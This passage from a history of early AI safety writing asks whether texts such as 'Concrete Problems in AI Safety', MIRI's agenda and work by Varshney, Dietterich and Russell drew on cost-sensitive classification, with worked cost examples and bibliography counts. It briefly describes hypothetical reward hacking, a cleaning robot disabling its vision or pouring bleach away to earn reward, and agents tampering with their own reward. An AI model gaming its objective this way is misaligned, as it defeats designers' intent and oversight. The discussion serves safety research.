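Of the early safety texts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was the most likely to cite Elkan or Chow. Amodei, Olah and four colleagues wrote it as machine-learning researchers for other machine-learning researchers, whereas Russell and colleagues wrote for AI researchers of every kind, and most earlier safety writers drew on philosophy and economics. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and some had trained speech recognition systems. They wanted to describe safety problems "in terms of classic methods in machine learning", and one of the two methods they named was supervised classification, the main setting for cost-sensitive learning.

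### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It describes five problems, illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or it might disable its own vision if it earns reward for seeing no mess. Better learning doesn't help with either problem, since the robot is already doing what the objective rewards.

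Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers know the right objective, or can at least recognise good work, but checking often is impractical. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw out things that probably don't belong to anyone and set aside things that might, such as a phone. Asking the staff about every object would take too much time, so the robot has to learn from a few answers and from signals that are easier to get, such as whether it can see dirt on the floor.

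The problems of safe exploration and distributional shift can arise even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from the wrong data. A robot that experiments with mopping should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot that learned to clean in a factory may use cleaning materials that do a lot of harm in an office.

Training a classifier to minimize the number of its errors, when it should minimize their total cost, would count as a case of the wrong objective, since more data would not correct the problem.

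### The 170 references

The July 2016 version has 170 references, spread over the paper like this:

| Part of the paper | References | Mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 15 | Recent successes of AI and worries about its effects |
| Overview | 1 | An essay by one of the authors |
| Side effects | 12 | Robust control, an agent's influence on its surroundings, shutdown |
| Reward hacking | 26 | AI safety theory, advertising systems, adversarial examples |
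| Scalable oversight | 10 | Learning from sparse or approximate labels |
| Safe exploration | 17 | Reinforcement learning that avoids disasters |
| Distributional shift | 63 | Statistics, learning theory, econometrics, causal inference |
| Related efforts | 42 | Software verification, AI safety, fairness, privacy, security, policy |

The numbers add up to 186 because 16 references appear in two parts. Sorting the list by field takes some judgement, but roughly 51 references are on supervised and statistical machine learning, 28 on AI safety, 27 on reinforcement learning and related problems, and 20 on fairness, privacy, security, transparency or policy. About 15 are on statistics and causal inference, 11 on control and verification, 11 on economics and econometrics, and 7 on other subjects.

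None of the 170 references is about classification with unequal error costs. Elkan appears once, as a co-author of a 2014 survey of differential privacy, a way of learning from personal data while limiting what anyone can find out about any one person. Amodei and colleagues cited the survey twice, both times as an example of work on privacy.

One reference, however, does use cost-sensitive classification. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) is about contextual bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the reward only for the action it picked. A news site that shows a reader one of four headlines finds out whether the reader clicks on that headline, but not what would have happened with the other three. The paper's method therefore estimates a reward for every action, dividing the chosen action's reward by the probability of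 choosing it and giving the other actions zero. If the site showed a headline with probability 1/4 and the reader clicked, the headline gets 4 instead of 1. The site shows that headline in only a quarter of the rounds, so the estimate is right on average.

Each past round then becomes a training example with a reward for every possible answer. A cost-sensitive learner searches for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest total

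Σ r_t(π(x_t)),

where x_t is what the program knew about the reader in round t and r_t(a) is the estimated reward for action a. Subtracting each reward from 1 turns it into a cost. Agarwal and colleagues took the cost-sensitive learner as given and worked out how to call on it as rarely as possible.

Bandit researchers were open about this connection. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) equates cost-sensitive classification with the version of the problem in which the program sees every reward. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) gives a cost-sensitive learner as the main example of the component the algorithms rely on, and cites Agarwal and colleagues. Anyone who looked up the Agarwal paper would have come across cost-sensitive learning in its abstract. Amodei and colleagues cited the paper for another reason, in a sentence about feedback loops in systems that place online advertisements.

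### The price of a question

The reference nearest to the reject option is *On-the-Job Learning with Bayesian Decision Theory* (Werling, Liang and colleagues, 2015). It describes a system that starts with no training data and sends questions to paid online workers while it does its job. In one task, the system had to mark which words name a person, a place or an organisation. In the paper's example, the tweet "Soup on George str.", "George" could be a man or part of an address. The system can send the word to a worker, wait for a reply, send it out again or submit its answer. It also learns from the replies, so it needs fewer of them over time.

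The system aims for the highest expected utility, which they defined as

expected accuracy − (number of questions × price of a question + time taken × price of time).

Finding the exact best sequence of questions would take too much computation, so the system simulates many possible sequences and picks the most promising next step. On the naming task it scored 88.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones, and it asked 0.45 questions per word. Taking the majority answer from five workers on every word scored 87.3. A classifier that had seen the correct answers to all earlier examples, but could not ask questions, scored 60.9.

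Turney had listed the price of a teacher among the costs of learning, so this work belongs to the wider field. But its measure of accuracy doesn't distinguish a harmless mistake from a disastrous one, and that difference affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose a patient has a 3% chance of cancer, and the scan reader can buy a second opinion that is right 70% of the time, the figure that Werling and colleagues assumed for their workers. "Healthy" remains the more likely answer whatever the second opinion is, so one such opinion is worth nothing to a system that maximises accuracy.

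With a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, it is worth a good deal. Without it, the best the program can do is raise the alarm, at an expected cost of 0.97. If it buys the opinion and follows it, the expected cost is

0.97 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.3 × 50 = 0.291 + 0.45,

or about 0.74. The program should pay for the opinion if the price is below 0.23, almost a quarter of the cost of a false alarm.

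Amodei and colleagues cited this work for its method for locating the uncertain parts of a complicated output, which helps a system decide what to ask. In the same passage, they pointed out that the right question may be unclear and there may be no time to ask it. They didn't weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of making a mistake.

### What they took from statistics and econometrics

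More than a third of the references appear in the discussion of distributional shift, which cites a wide range of work. Amodei and colleagues considered reweighting the training data as one remedy. Suppose 10% of the cleaning robot's training examples come from factories and 90% from offices, but the robot will spend half its time in each. Giving each factory example a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each office example a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, makes the training data resemble the job. An engineer who counts each cancer patient 50 times also reweights the data, but for a different reason. The method assumes that the same input calls for the same answer in both places, and Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this beforehand. It also works badly when the two settings differ greatly, because the estimates become very unstable.

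"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes from econometrics the idea of a partially specified model, which makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and leaves the rest open. In its example, the outcome equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero whatever the inputs are. That is enough to recover the weights, and forecasts made with them will have the lowest possible squared error even if the mix of inputs changes later.

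But squared error penalizes a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. For an electricity supplier, a shortage might be nine times as bad as a surplus of the same size. The best forecast is then the level that demand exceeds only 10% of the time. To find that level, the supplier needs to know more about the noise than the econometric method assumes, because knowing that the noise averages zero isn't enough.

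The bibliography is only a rough record of what Amodei and colleagues had read. For a standard econometric estimation technique, they cited "Networks and economic life", a chapter by Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr in a handbook of economic sociology, apparently because of a mix-up of names. They also listed one paper on advertising systems twice, as a preprint and as a journal article.

They came closest to the idea that some mistakes are much worse than others in the section on safe exploration, which cites work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. Suppose one way of mopping earns the robot 10 every day, while another earns 12 on 99 days out of 100 and −100 on the remaining day, when water gets into a socket. The second way has the higher average:

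0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88.

An ordinary agent would choose the second way. An agent that judges each way by the average of its worst 5% of days would compare 10 with −10.4 and choose the first. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions methods that optimise the worst case, limit the probability of a very bad result or penalise variability. All of these methods take the −100 as given and change how much weight the agent gives it, whereas a designer would use a cost matrix to specify the −100 itself.

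### "Less prior work exists"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains early on why some sections review more literature than others. It says that distributional shift and safe exploration have a sizable body of earlier research, and that on wrong objective functions, "where less prior work exists", it will mostly offer its own ideas. The bibliography fits this description, with 79 references for distributional shift and safe exploration and 37 for side effects and reward hacking, the two problems caused by wrong objective functions. But these counts are weak evidence that less prior work existed, because Amodei and colleagues chose to review one literature more thoroughly than the other.

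Amodei and colleagues were right about objectives that an agent can exploit or that ignore most of its surroundings. Among their 12 references on side effects, the only earlier discussion of the problem itself was an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong, "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed". Most of the others supplied tools to borrow, such as methods from control theory for keeping a machine within reach of a safe state. About a third of the references on reward hacking came from AI safety writing, and Amodei and colleagues considered the research on that problem mostly theoretical.

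"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Weld and Etzioni near the end for an early call to formalise Asimov's law, and notes that their work focused mainly on classical planning. The section on side effects doesn't mention them, although their constraints were a direct attempt to solve that problem 22 years earlier.

The phrase "wrong objective function" is also much broader than the examples require. Accuracy is the wrong objective for a program that reads cancer scans, and researchers had been working on that kind of mistake for almost sixty years, since Chow's 1957 paper. They had methods for costs that vary from case to case, are unknown, or change after the system is in use. In Elkan's German credit example, experts even wrote down an objective that did not measure what the bank wanted.

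This research would have supported one of the paper's arguments. Amodei and colleagues expected some readers to object that a bad objective is one designer's mistake and so not a subject for research. They answered that wrong objectives have general causes, such as a robot's incomplete view of the room. Elkan had made a similar case on a small scale when he traced the error in the credit matrix to inconsistent baselines, which could mislead anyone who draws up such a table.

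Still, all the work on cost-sensitive learning started from a list of possible errors. Amodei and colleagues were worried about harms that nobody had thought to list, a problem on which there was little to cite. They wrote that "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption".

### The confident wrong diagnosis

The paper's closest example to the scan reader is in the section on distributional shift, where Amodei and colleagues warned that a classifier might make a wrong medical diagnosis "with such high confidence that the data isn't flagged for human inspection". This is a reject option that fails because the classifier's confidence is wrong.

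"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not mention whether the wrong diagnosis is a missed disease or a false alarm, or what it costs. Yet a classifier can make the dangerous mistake without being overconfident. Suppose the program flags only cases in which its confidence is below 90%, and that 100 patients each have a 5% chance of cancer. The program is correctly 95% confident that each patient is healthy, so it sends them all home, including about five who have cancer. If a missed cancer costs 50 and a referral to a radiologist costs 0.5, sending everyone home has an expected cost of 250, while referring everyone would have cost 50.

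A cost matrix would not have fixed the failure that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes. If the true chance of cancer is 30% but the program puts it at 0.1% because the scan is of an unfamiliar kind, and a missed cancer has a cost of 50, then the expected cost of clearing the patient appears to be only 0.05. The program would clear the patient under any sensible set of costs. Overconfidence on unfamiliar cases was the harder problem, and it was natural for a section on distributional shift to concentrate on that.

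The omission goes a little beyond one example. In the same section, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system performs reasonably in a new setting if it often performs well and can detect when it is performing badly. A system could meet both conditions and still make its few mistakes on the patients for whom they are fatal.

The lost phone example is the closest "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes to using unequal costs. A robot that throws out only things unlikely to belong to anyone seems to use a low threshold for keeping them. If throwing away someone's phone is 200 times as bad as keeping a piece of rubbish, the robot should keep an object if the chance that it has an owner is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. But the paper doesn't assign a cost to either mistake, and the example may only illustrate that phones are more likely than sweet wrappers to have owners.

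The grade is therefore "absent". A stricter reader might change it to "cited" because of the bandit paper, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't draw on the cost-sensitive part of that work. A safety writer could have addressed the subject in 2016, since Kush Varshney started from loss functions and the costs of errors in a paper that year.

### Two other reference lists

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *New paper* (2016), the blog post announcing the report on 27 July, MIRI promised to explain how the topics related to the agenda of Amodei and colleagues. None of the report's roughly 112 references has a title about unequal error costs. Taylor and colleagues retold the tank story, with American and Soviet tanks, and added a similar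 one from Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had once trained a classifier that told insects apart by the bubbles in the microscope slides. They wanted a classifier that would notice such an ambiguity and ask. They rejected methods that are right 95% of the time, since a single error might be unacceptable, and preferred KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), a framework that Amodei and colleagues also cited. A KWIK program answers only when all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree, and otherwise returns "don't know". This is like Chow's rule when an error is so much worse than abstaining that the program must be certain before it answers, except that KWIK limits the number of abstentions instead of assigning them a cost. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. Elsewhere Taylor and colleagues mentioned "ad-hoc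 cost functions" for harms such as tearing down the neighbours' houses for building materials, but set them aside because designers cannot foresee every harm. The grade is "absent".

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. None of its roughly 210 references has a title about unequal error costs either. Its section on value specification covers learning from human choices, agents that tamper with their own reward, side effects and moral theory, with a short paragraph on connections with economics. Cost-sensitive learning would have fitted best in the discussion of safe learning, which notes that a standard game-playing agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. One proposed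 remedy is a second network that learns from human examples to recognise dangerous actions and blocks them. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. This network is a classifier whose two kinds of error are very unequal, because blocking a harmless action wastes a move while missing a dangerous one can be fatal. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the network should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic. The review says only that the network steps in when an action is rated too dangerous and does not discuss where to set that threshold, so it is also graded "absent".

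## Which safety authors did start from loss functions and error costs?

In January 2016, five months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, Varshney, a researcher at IBM, approached safety through the loss function. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) asked what the standard way of training a model leaves out when its mistakes can hurt people. Thomas Dietterich, whom Russell and colleagues had thanked, published on cost-sensitive learning in 2000 and on AI safety in 2015. Stuart Russell later blamed a notorious error in Google's photo software on a program that treated all mistakes as equally bad. These three examples are evidence against the view that safety writers simply overlooked error costs.

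### A definition of safety built on cost

Varshney took a definition of safety from Niklas Möller, who writes on risk theory, and applied it to machine learning. Safety in this sense means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, and more knowledge could in principle reduce it.

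If the scan-reading program misses 2% of cancers, that is a risk, and the clinic can calculate with it. If the clinic buys a new scanner and nobody knows how often the program will miss a cancer on its images, that is epistemic uncertainty. Varshney acknowledged that some decision theorists would put a probability on that too, but he kept risk and epistemic uncertainty separate.

If the threshold for harm is set at 10, a thousand errors that cost 9 each are not a safety problem, but a single error that costs 11 is. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), an expanded version of the paper, makes this odd result easier to accept by explaining that designers should still minimise the expected cost of small errors in the usual way, and that only harmful errors call for extra work to reduce uncertainty.

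Varshney used the definition to divide applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors can change someone's life and the training data may not resemble future cases. Type B includes choosing which news story to put at the top of a web page, where errors do little harm and the designers can learn from billions of clicks. Varshney thought ordinary training was good enough for type B.

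### What the average loss leaves out

Ordinary training looks for the model h with the lowest average loss on the training examples,

(1/m) × Σ L(h(x_i), y_i),

where m is the number of examples, x_i is what the program knows about case i, h(x_i) is its answer, y_i is the true answer, and L is the loss function. With enough examples, this average comes close to the true risk.

That guarantee fails if the examples come from a different population than the later cases. Even examples from the right population may include very few people of a certain kind, and the model's answers for those people then depend on its built-in assumptions. Varshney also pointed out that a guarantee about averages gives little assurance to a doctor who uses the model on a handful of patients. A model that is wrong about 1% of patients has a 9.6% chance of being wrong about at least one of the next ten, which would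 make its error rate for those ten at least 10%.

Varshney also objected to L itself. Loss functions usually measure an abstract distance between the predicted and true answers, such as the squared difference, but he argued that they should reflect loss of life or quality of life. He cited Kiri Wagstaff's 2012 paper "Machine Learning that Matters" for this point. He added that the harm an error does to people may depend on the case as well as on the predicted and true answers, so the loss should have the form L(x, h(x), y). For instance, missing a slow-growing tumour may matter far more in a patient of 30 than in one of 95.

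This was a fair description of common practice, but cost-sensitive learning had dealt with both points by 2001. A cost matrix is a loss function that does not measure distance, and Elkan's rule for credit card fraud let the cost vary from case to case with the size of the purchase. Varshney believed that nobody had analysed machine learning with a precise decision-theoretic definition of safety. That may well have been true, since Elkan and his colleagues wrote about costs and did not call the subject safety.

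### Applicant, lender and society

A designer who wants to use human costs has to decide whose costs to use. Varshney's example is a program that approves loans. The lender wants it to approve people who will repay, the applicant wants to be approved regardless, and society wants it not to discriminate by race or gender.

Varshney gave no numbers, but a cost matrix for the first two might look like this:

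| | Lender's cost | Applicant's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve someone who will repay | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse someone who would have repaid | 1 | 1 |
| Approve someone who will default | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse someone who would have defaulted | 0 | 1 |

The lender's column is an ordinary cost matrix. The applicant's column breaks one of Elkan's reasonableness conditions, because refusing a future defaulter is the correct prediction and yet costs more than the wrong one. The policy with the lowest expected cost is then to approve everyone. (An applicant who thinks ahead might put some cost on a loan that ends in default, which would change the column.)

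Society's aim does not fit into a table of this kind at all, because it compares groups and each entry in the table is about one person. Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote it as a constraint on training:

harm to the protected group / harm to everyone else ≤ 5/4.

The January paper got this backwards by requiring the ratio to be at least 4/5, which sets a minimum for the harm to the protected group and no maximum. The mistake probably came from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, which compares how often employers select people from different groups. Being selected is a benefit, so a minimum makes sense there.

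As printed, even the corrected formula adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the formula would allow its members 11.25 times as much risk per person as everyone else. Varshney and Alemzadeh surely meant risk per person, so the slip resembles the one in the German credit matrix.

They had met the problem in a project on loans for solar panels in rural India. The application forms included surnames, which in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Using the surname made the program a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. Dropping the surname did not ensure fairness, because other details on the form could be correlated with it.

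### Four strategies from engineering

After finding average loss inadequate, Varshney turned to how engineers make bridges, boilers and trains safe. Möller and Sven Ove Hansson had sorted these methods into four strategies, and Varshney looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. In machine learning, designers can exclude information that does not cause the outcome and require models that people can read. Varshney and Alemzadeh described a program for predicting which IBM employees would resign within six months. Because its rules were readable, the team noticed that some relied on contracts that obliged people to stay for a fixed time after IBM had bought their company. That pattern was not going to last, and no choice of error costs would have revealed it.

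Safety reserves are the extra strength that an engineer builds into a beam in case the load is heavier than expected. The counterpart is to choose a model that does tolerably well under every plausible assumption. Let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know, R(h,θ) for the risk of model h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model for that θ. The designer then picks the model with the smallest value of

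max over θ of [R(h,θ) − R*(θ)],

which is the most that the model could lose by comparison with the best choice. Varshney also gave a version with a ratio in place of the difference.

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two scan readers without knowing whether 1% or 20% of its patients will have cancer. Reader A catches 95% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 30% of healthy patients. Reader B catches 70% and raises a false alarm for 5%. With a cost of 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the expected costs per patient are:

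| | 1% have cancer | 20% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Reader B | 0.20 | 3.04 |

The clinic should pick A, because it would lose at most 0.12 compared with the better reader, whereas it could lose 2.30 by picking B. If the two errors had equal costs, the clinic should pick B by the same calculation.

"Safe fail" means that a system stays safe when it breaks down, like an electrical fuse. Varshney put the reject option, where a person takes over the cases that the model declines, in this category. Models usually abstain near the boundary between two classes, but distance from that boundary means little for unfamiliar cases, so Varshney wanted people to examine every case with a rare combination of features. One such case in the IBM data was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Varshney and Alemzadeh added that nobody can step in within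 milliseconds, so a fast machine needs something more like the dead man's switch on a train. They did not specify a loss for abstaining or include Chow's formula.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system, such as training and warning signs. Varshney suggested software that guides non-specialists through setting up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

Of these strategies, only safety reserves include error costs in a calculation. The others mostly deal with uncertainty. Although Varshney began with error costs, he concluded that the larger gap in standard machine learning was its neglect of uncertainty.

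In the expanded paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh discussed where costs might come from, a question Elkan had left to the user. They mentioned asking people directly, but a surgical robot can produce far too many outcomes for that. They proposed learning the costs from records of past accidents. Alemzadeh had helped analyse 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots, which describe what went wrong, how severe it was and how the surgical team recovered.

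### What Varshney cited

None of the January paper's 20 references is by Elkan, Domingos, Turney or Zadrozny. One is co-written by Foster Provost, but it is about finding cases in which a model is confidently wrong. The reference closest to cost-sensitive learning is a 2013 paper that Varshney co-wrote on error bounds "for different operating points", meaning different chosen balances between false alarms and misses. Varshney wanted losses to reflect how bad each error is, so the grade is "used without citation", though a generous reader could raise it to "cited" because of the 2013 paper.

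The August 2017 version of Varshney and Alemzadeh's expanded paper clearly cites work on cost-sensitive learning. Its 54 references include Provost and Fawcett's 2001 paper on imprecise environments and a 2010 paper by Mark Davenport and colleagues on Neyman-Pearson classification. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the designer sets a limit on one kind of error, such as false alarms for at most 5% of healthy patients, and trains the classifier to make as few of the other kind as possible. The designer doesn't have to state how many false alarms a miss is worth, although any limit implies some answer.

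Varshney and Alemzadeh cited both works in their passage on safety reserves to support a point about uncertain class frequencies and wrongly labelled training data. They did not cite either work for unequal costs, although Provost and Fawcett had treated uncertain costs and uncertain class frequencies as parts of one problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out after Varshney's January paper but before the 2017 version, which does not mention it. Amodei and colleagues do not cite Varshney among their 170 references either. Yet both groups worried about training data that do not match the world and about models that should hand a case to a person. Varshney had some contact with the wider debate, since the first item in both of his reference lists is an article about AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on the subject.

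### Thomas Dietterich, before and after

Dietterich is the best test of what a missing citation means, because he undoubtedly knew the field. *Bootstrap Methods for the Cost-Sensitive Evaluation of Classifiers* (Margineantu and Dietterich, 2000) addresses how to judge a classifier when its errors have different costs. This is difficult because a few high-cost errors can decide the result. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, ten of whom have cancer, and one program misses one cancer while another misses two. If a miss has a cost of 50 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, the extra miss counts as much as 50 false alarms. The bootstrap is a general method for estimating how far to trust such a difference. The researcher draws many new sets of 1,000 at random from the test results, allowing repeats, and sees how much the total cost varies between sets.

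Fifteen years later, Dietterich was president of the main professional association for AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the association, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) urged computer scientists to work on five kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly instructed systems, the handover of control between people and machines, and automation's effects on jobs and wealth.

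They named the risk from bad instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, it might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger everyone on the road. They thought that this problem was not new and that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on it. They argued that an AI system should work out what people intend and know when to stop and ask.

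Dietterich and Horvitz did not describe the car's mistake as a missing cost, though a designer could. None of their ten references is about learning with unequal error costs. The nearest is Horvitz's 1999 paper on software that shares a task with its user, which uses expected utility to decide whether the software should act, ask or do nothing. The viewpoint is only three pages long and assigns no costs to errors, so its grade is "absent".

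Dietterich had much more room in his presidential address to the association, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which listed eight ideas for making AI systems reliable when they know too little about the world. He defined a loss function as a measure of how bad it is to predict one answer when another is true, which is what a cost matrix records. But he used the definition only to explain regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that they do not memorise their training data.

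Another of the eight ideas was to judge a plan by its worst outcomes, as the agent in the mopping example did with its worst 5% of days. Dietterich gave the example of a conservation policy that has good results on average but lets the species die out 25% of the time. He then reported a theorem by Shie Mannor and colleagues that an agent maximising the average of its worst 10% of outcomes behaves exactly like one maximising its ordinary average against an opponent who can change the probabilities by up to a factor of ten.

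In a single decision, the opponent does the most damage by making the worst outcomes more likely. If it multiplies the probability of the worst tenth of outcomes by ten, that probability rises to 100%, and the agent's ordinary average becomes the average of that tenth. So an agent that is cautious about bad luck is also protected against some errors in its own model.

Error costs would have helped most in the passage about insects. Dietterich's team had trained a program to recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects, which scientists count to monitor the health of streams. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the program assigned all of these to insect groups. When the team set the program to reject low-confidence images, it wrongly rejected 20% of the known insects and wrongly accepted 20% of the novel objects. Dietterich called these error rates unacceptably high.

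The setting at which the two error rates are equal is the best one only by coincidence, though researchers often report it because it gives them a single number to compare. In a separate test on recognising letters of the alphabet, Dietterich found that missing fewer than 5% of the novel letters meant rejecting 50% of the familiar ones. Suppose one insect detector could be set either way, and 100 of every 1,000 objects are novel. The equal setting misses 20 novel objects and wrongly rejects 180 insects, while the stricter one misses 5 and wrongly rejects 450. The stricter setting avoids 15 misses but adds 270 needless rejections, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a needless rejection. Dietterich had earlier worked in a field about choices like this, yet he does not say in the address how bad either error would be for the scientists.

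The long reference list omits work on cost-sensitive learning, Varshney's papers and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dietterich cites only one paper of his own, from 1986. The grade is again "absent", but here ignorance cannot be the reason. His interests had moved to what he called the unknown unknowns, things a system's model leaves out altogether. The Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for his project on detecting and explaining anomalies (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). In a later article, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018), Dietterich turned to the sociology of accidents, starting with Charles Perrow's book on why complicated technologies fail.

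### The album called "Gorillas"

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black man, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend in an album called "Gorillas". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm, Alciné was shocked, and more than 1,000 people shared his complaint on Twitter. Varshney would probably have put Google Photos in type B, for products with enormous amounts of data and mistakes that are nearly always trivial.

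Russell discussed the case in his 2019 book for a general audience, *Human Compatible*. He suggested that Google had trained the program to minimise errors while assigning every error the same cost, as if confusing a person with a gorilla were no worse than confusing two similar breeds of terrier. This is Russell's conjecture, not something Google reported. His explanation is the clearest use of cost-sensitive learning by a leading safety author, although it came a year after the period in which most of the early texts appeared.

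Russell thought that Google's picture-labeling program should be uncertain about the costs of its mistakes. It could then ask its designers now and then which of two mistakes is worse, and decline to label some pictures. He did not propose that Google should have written out the right cost matrix. A program with n labels can make n × (n − 1) different mistakes, which is 999,000 for 1,000 labels and nearly 9 million for 3,000.

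Suppose that leaving a picture without a label costs 1, and that the program thinks calling a person a gorilla has a 90% chance of costing 1 and a 10% chance of costing 1,000. The average is 100.9. If a picture has a 5% chance of showing a person, using the label has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100.9, or about 5, so the program should leave the picture alone, at a cost of 1. If it can ask first, it will use the label when the answer is 1 and hold back when the answer is 1,000, for an expected cost of

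0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

Asking the question is worth about 0.86 for this picture, and the answer will also be useful for every later picture. Turney had suggested a probability distribution over costs in 2000, and Chow had let machines abstain long before that. Russell's proposal combines the two and adds a conversation with the designer.

Whether equal costs caused the error depends on the probabilities the program assigned. If it gave Alciné's picture a 60% chance of showing a gorilla and a 40% chance of showing a person, equal costs were to blame, and almost any sensible cost matrix would have prevented the label. If it gave the person a chance of one in a million, even a cost of 10,000 for mislabelling a person would have made no difference, and the problem was what the program had learned. One common explanation of this second kind is that the training pictures included too few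 Black people. Both explanations could be true, since poor data may have brought the two probabilities close together and equal costs may then have allowed the wrong label.

Russell saw the photo album as a small case of a general problem. In his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he described a "standard model", shared by AI and several other fields, in which people fix an objective and a machine or method optimises it. His examples include statisticians who minimise expected loss and economists who maximise utility. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal and exception in an objective, so machines should remain uncertain about what people prefer. On this view, a better cost matrix is still a fixed objective, and textbook cost-sensitive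 learning is part of what Russell wanted to replace.

*Human Compatible* assigns different costs to different labelling errors, so it belongs at least in the "used without citation" category. It is unclear whether its notes also refer to work on cost-sensitive learning.

Google chose a blunter remedy than Russell's. WIRED tested Google Photos with 40,000 pictures, and the program found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Never using a label minimizes expected cost if the mistake has an infinite cost, and it can also be reasonable if the cost is finite. The service had 500 million users, and if each had 100 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a million would still put an offensive label on 50,000 pictures. The New York Times ran a similar test in 2023, also reported in the AI Incident Database.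 Google's program still could not find a gorilla, and Apple's did not return most primates either.

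## What did safety writers take from economics?

Other safety writers described bad objectives using three ideas from economics: Goodhart's law, externalities, and the theory of how to pay someone to act on your behalf. Economists have long studied what people do when a target or contract rewards something slightly different from what its author wanted. Some safety texts borrowed only a slogan, others worked out an analogy, and a few applied a theorem.

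### A throwaway line about money

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the measures used as targets seemed to have fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports Goodhart as saying that the line is better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

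*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, to some extent, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele compared Goodhart's law with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who also warned that old statistics mislead when policy changes. Lucas proposed basing forecasts on how rational people would react to the new policy.

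Russell and colleagues mentioned Goodhart's law in 2015, and Amodei and colleagues gave it a worked example a year later. In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more of the office, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The version of the law they quoted, that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is close to a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Amodei and colleagues also counted some feedback loops as a special case of the law. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, a small early lead in clicks can grow until clicks are no longer a good measure of which advertisements are useful.

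Using a cost matrix assumes that someone can tell when a mistake has happened. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since a measure becomes weaker evidence of success the harder an agent works to raise it. In 2016, safety writers were still using the law as a slogan with an example, and Goodhart had provided no theorem for them to borrow.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

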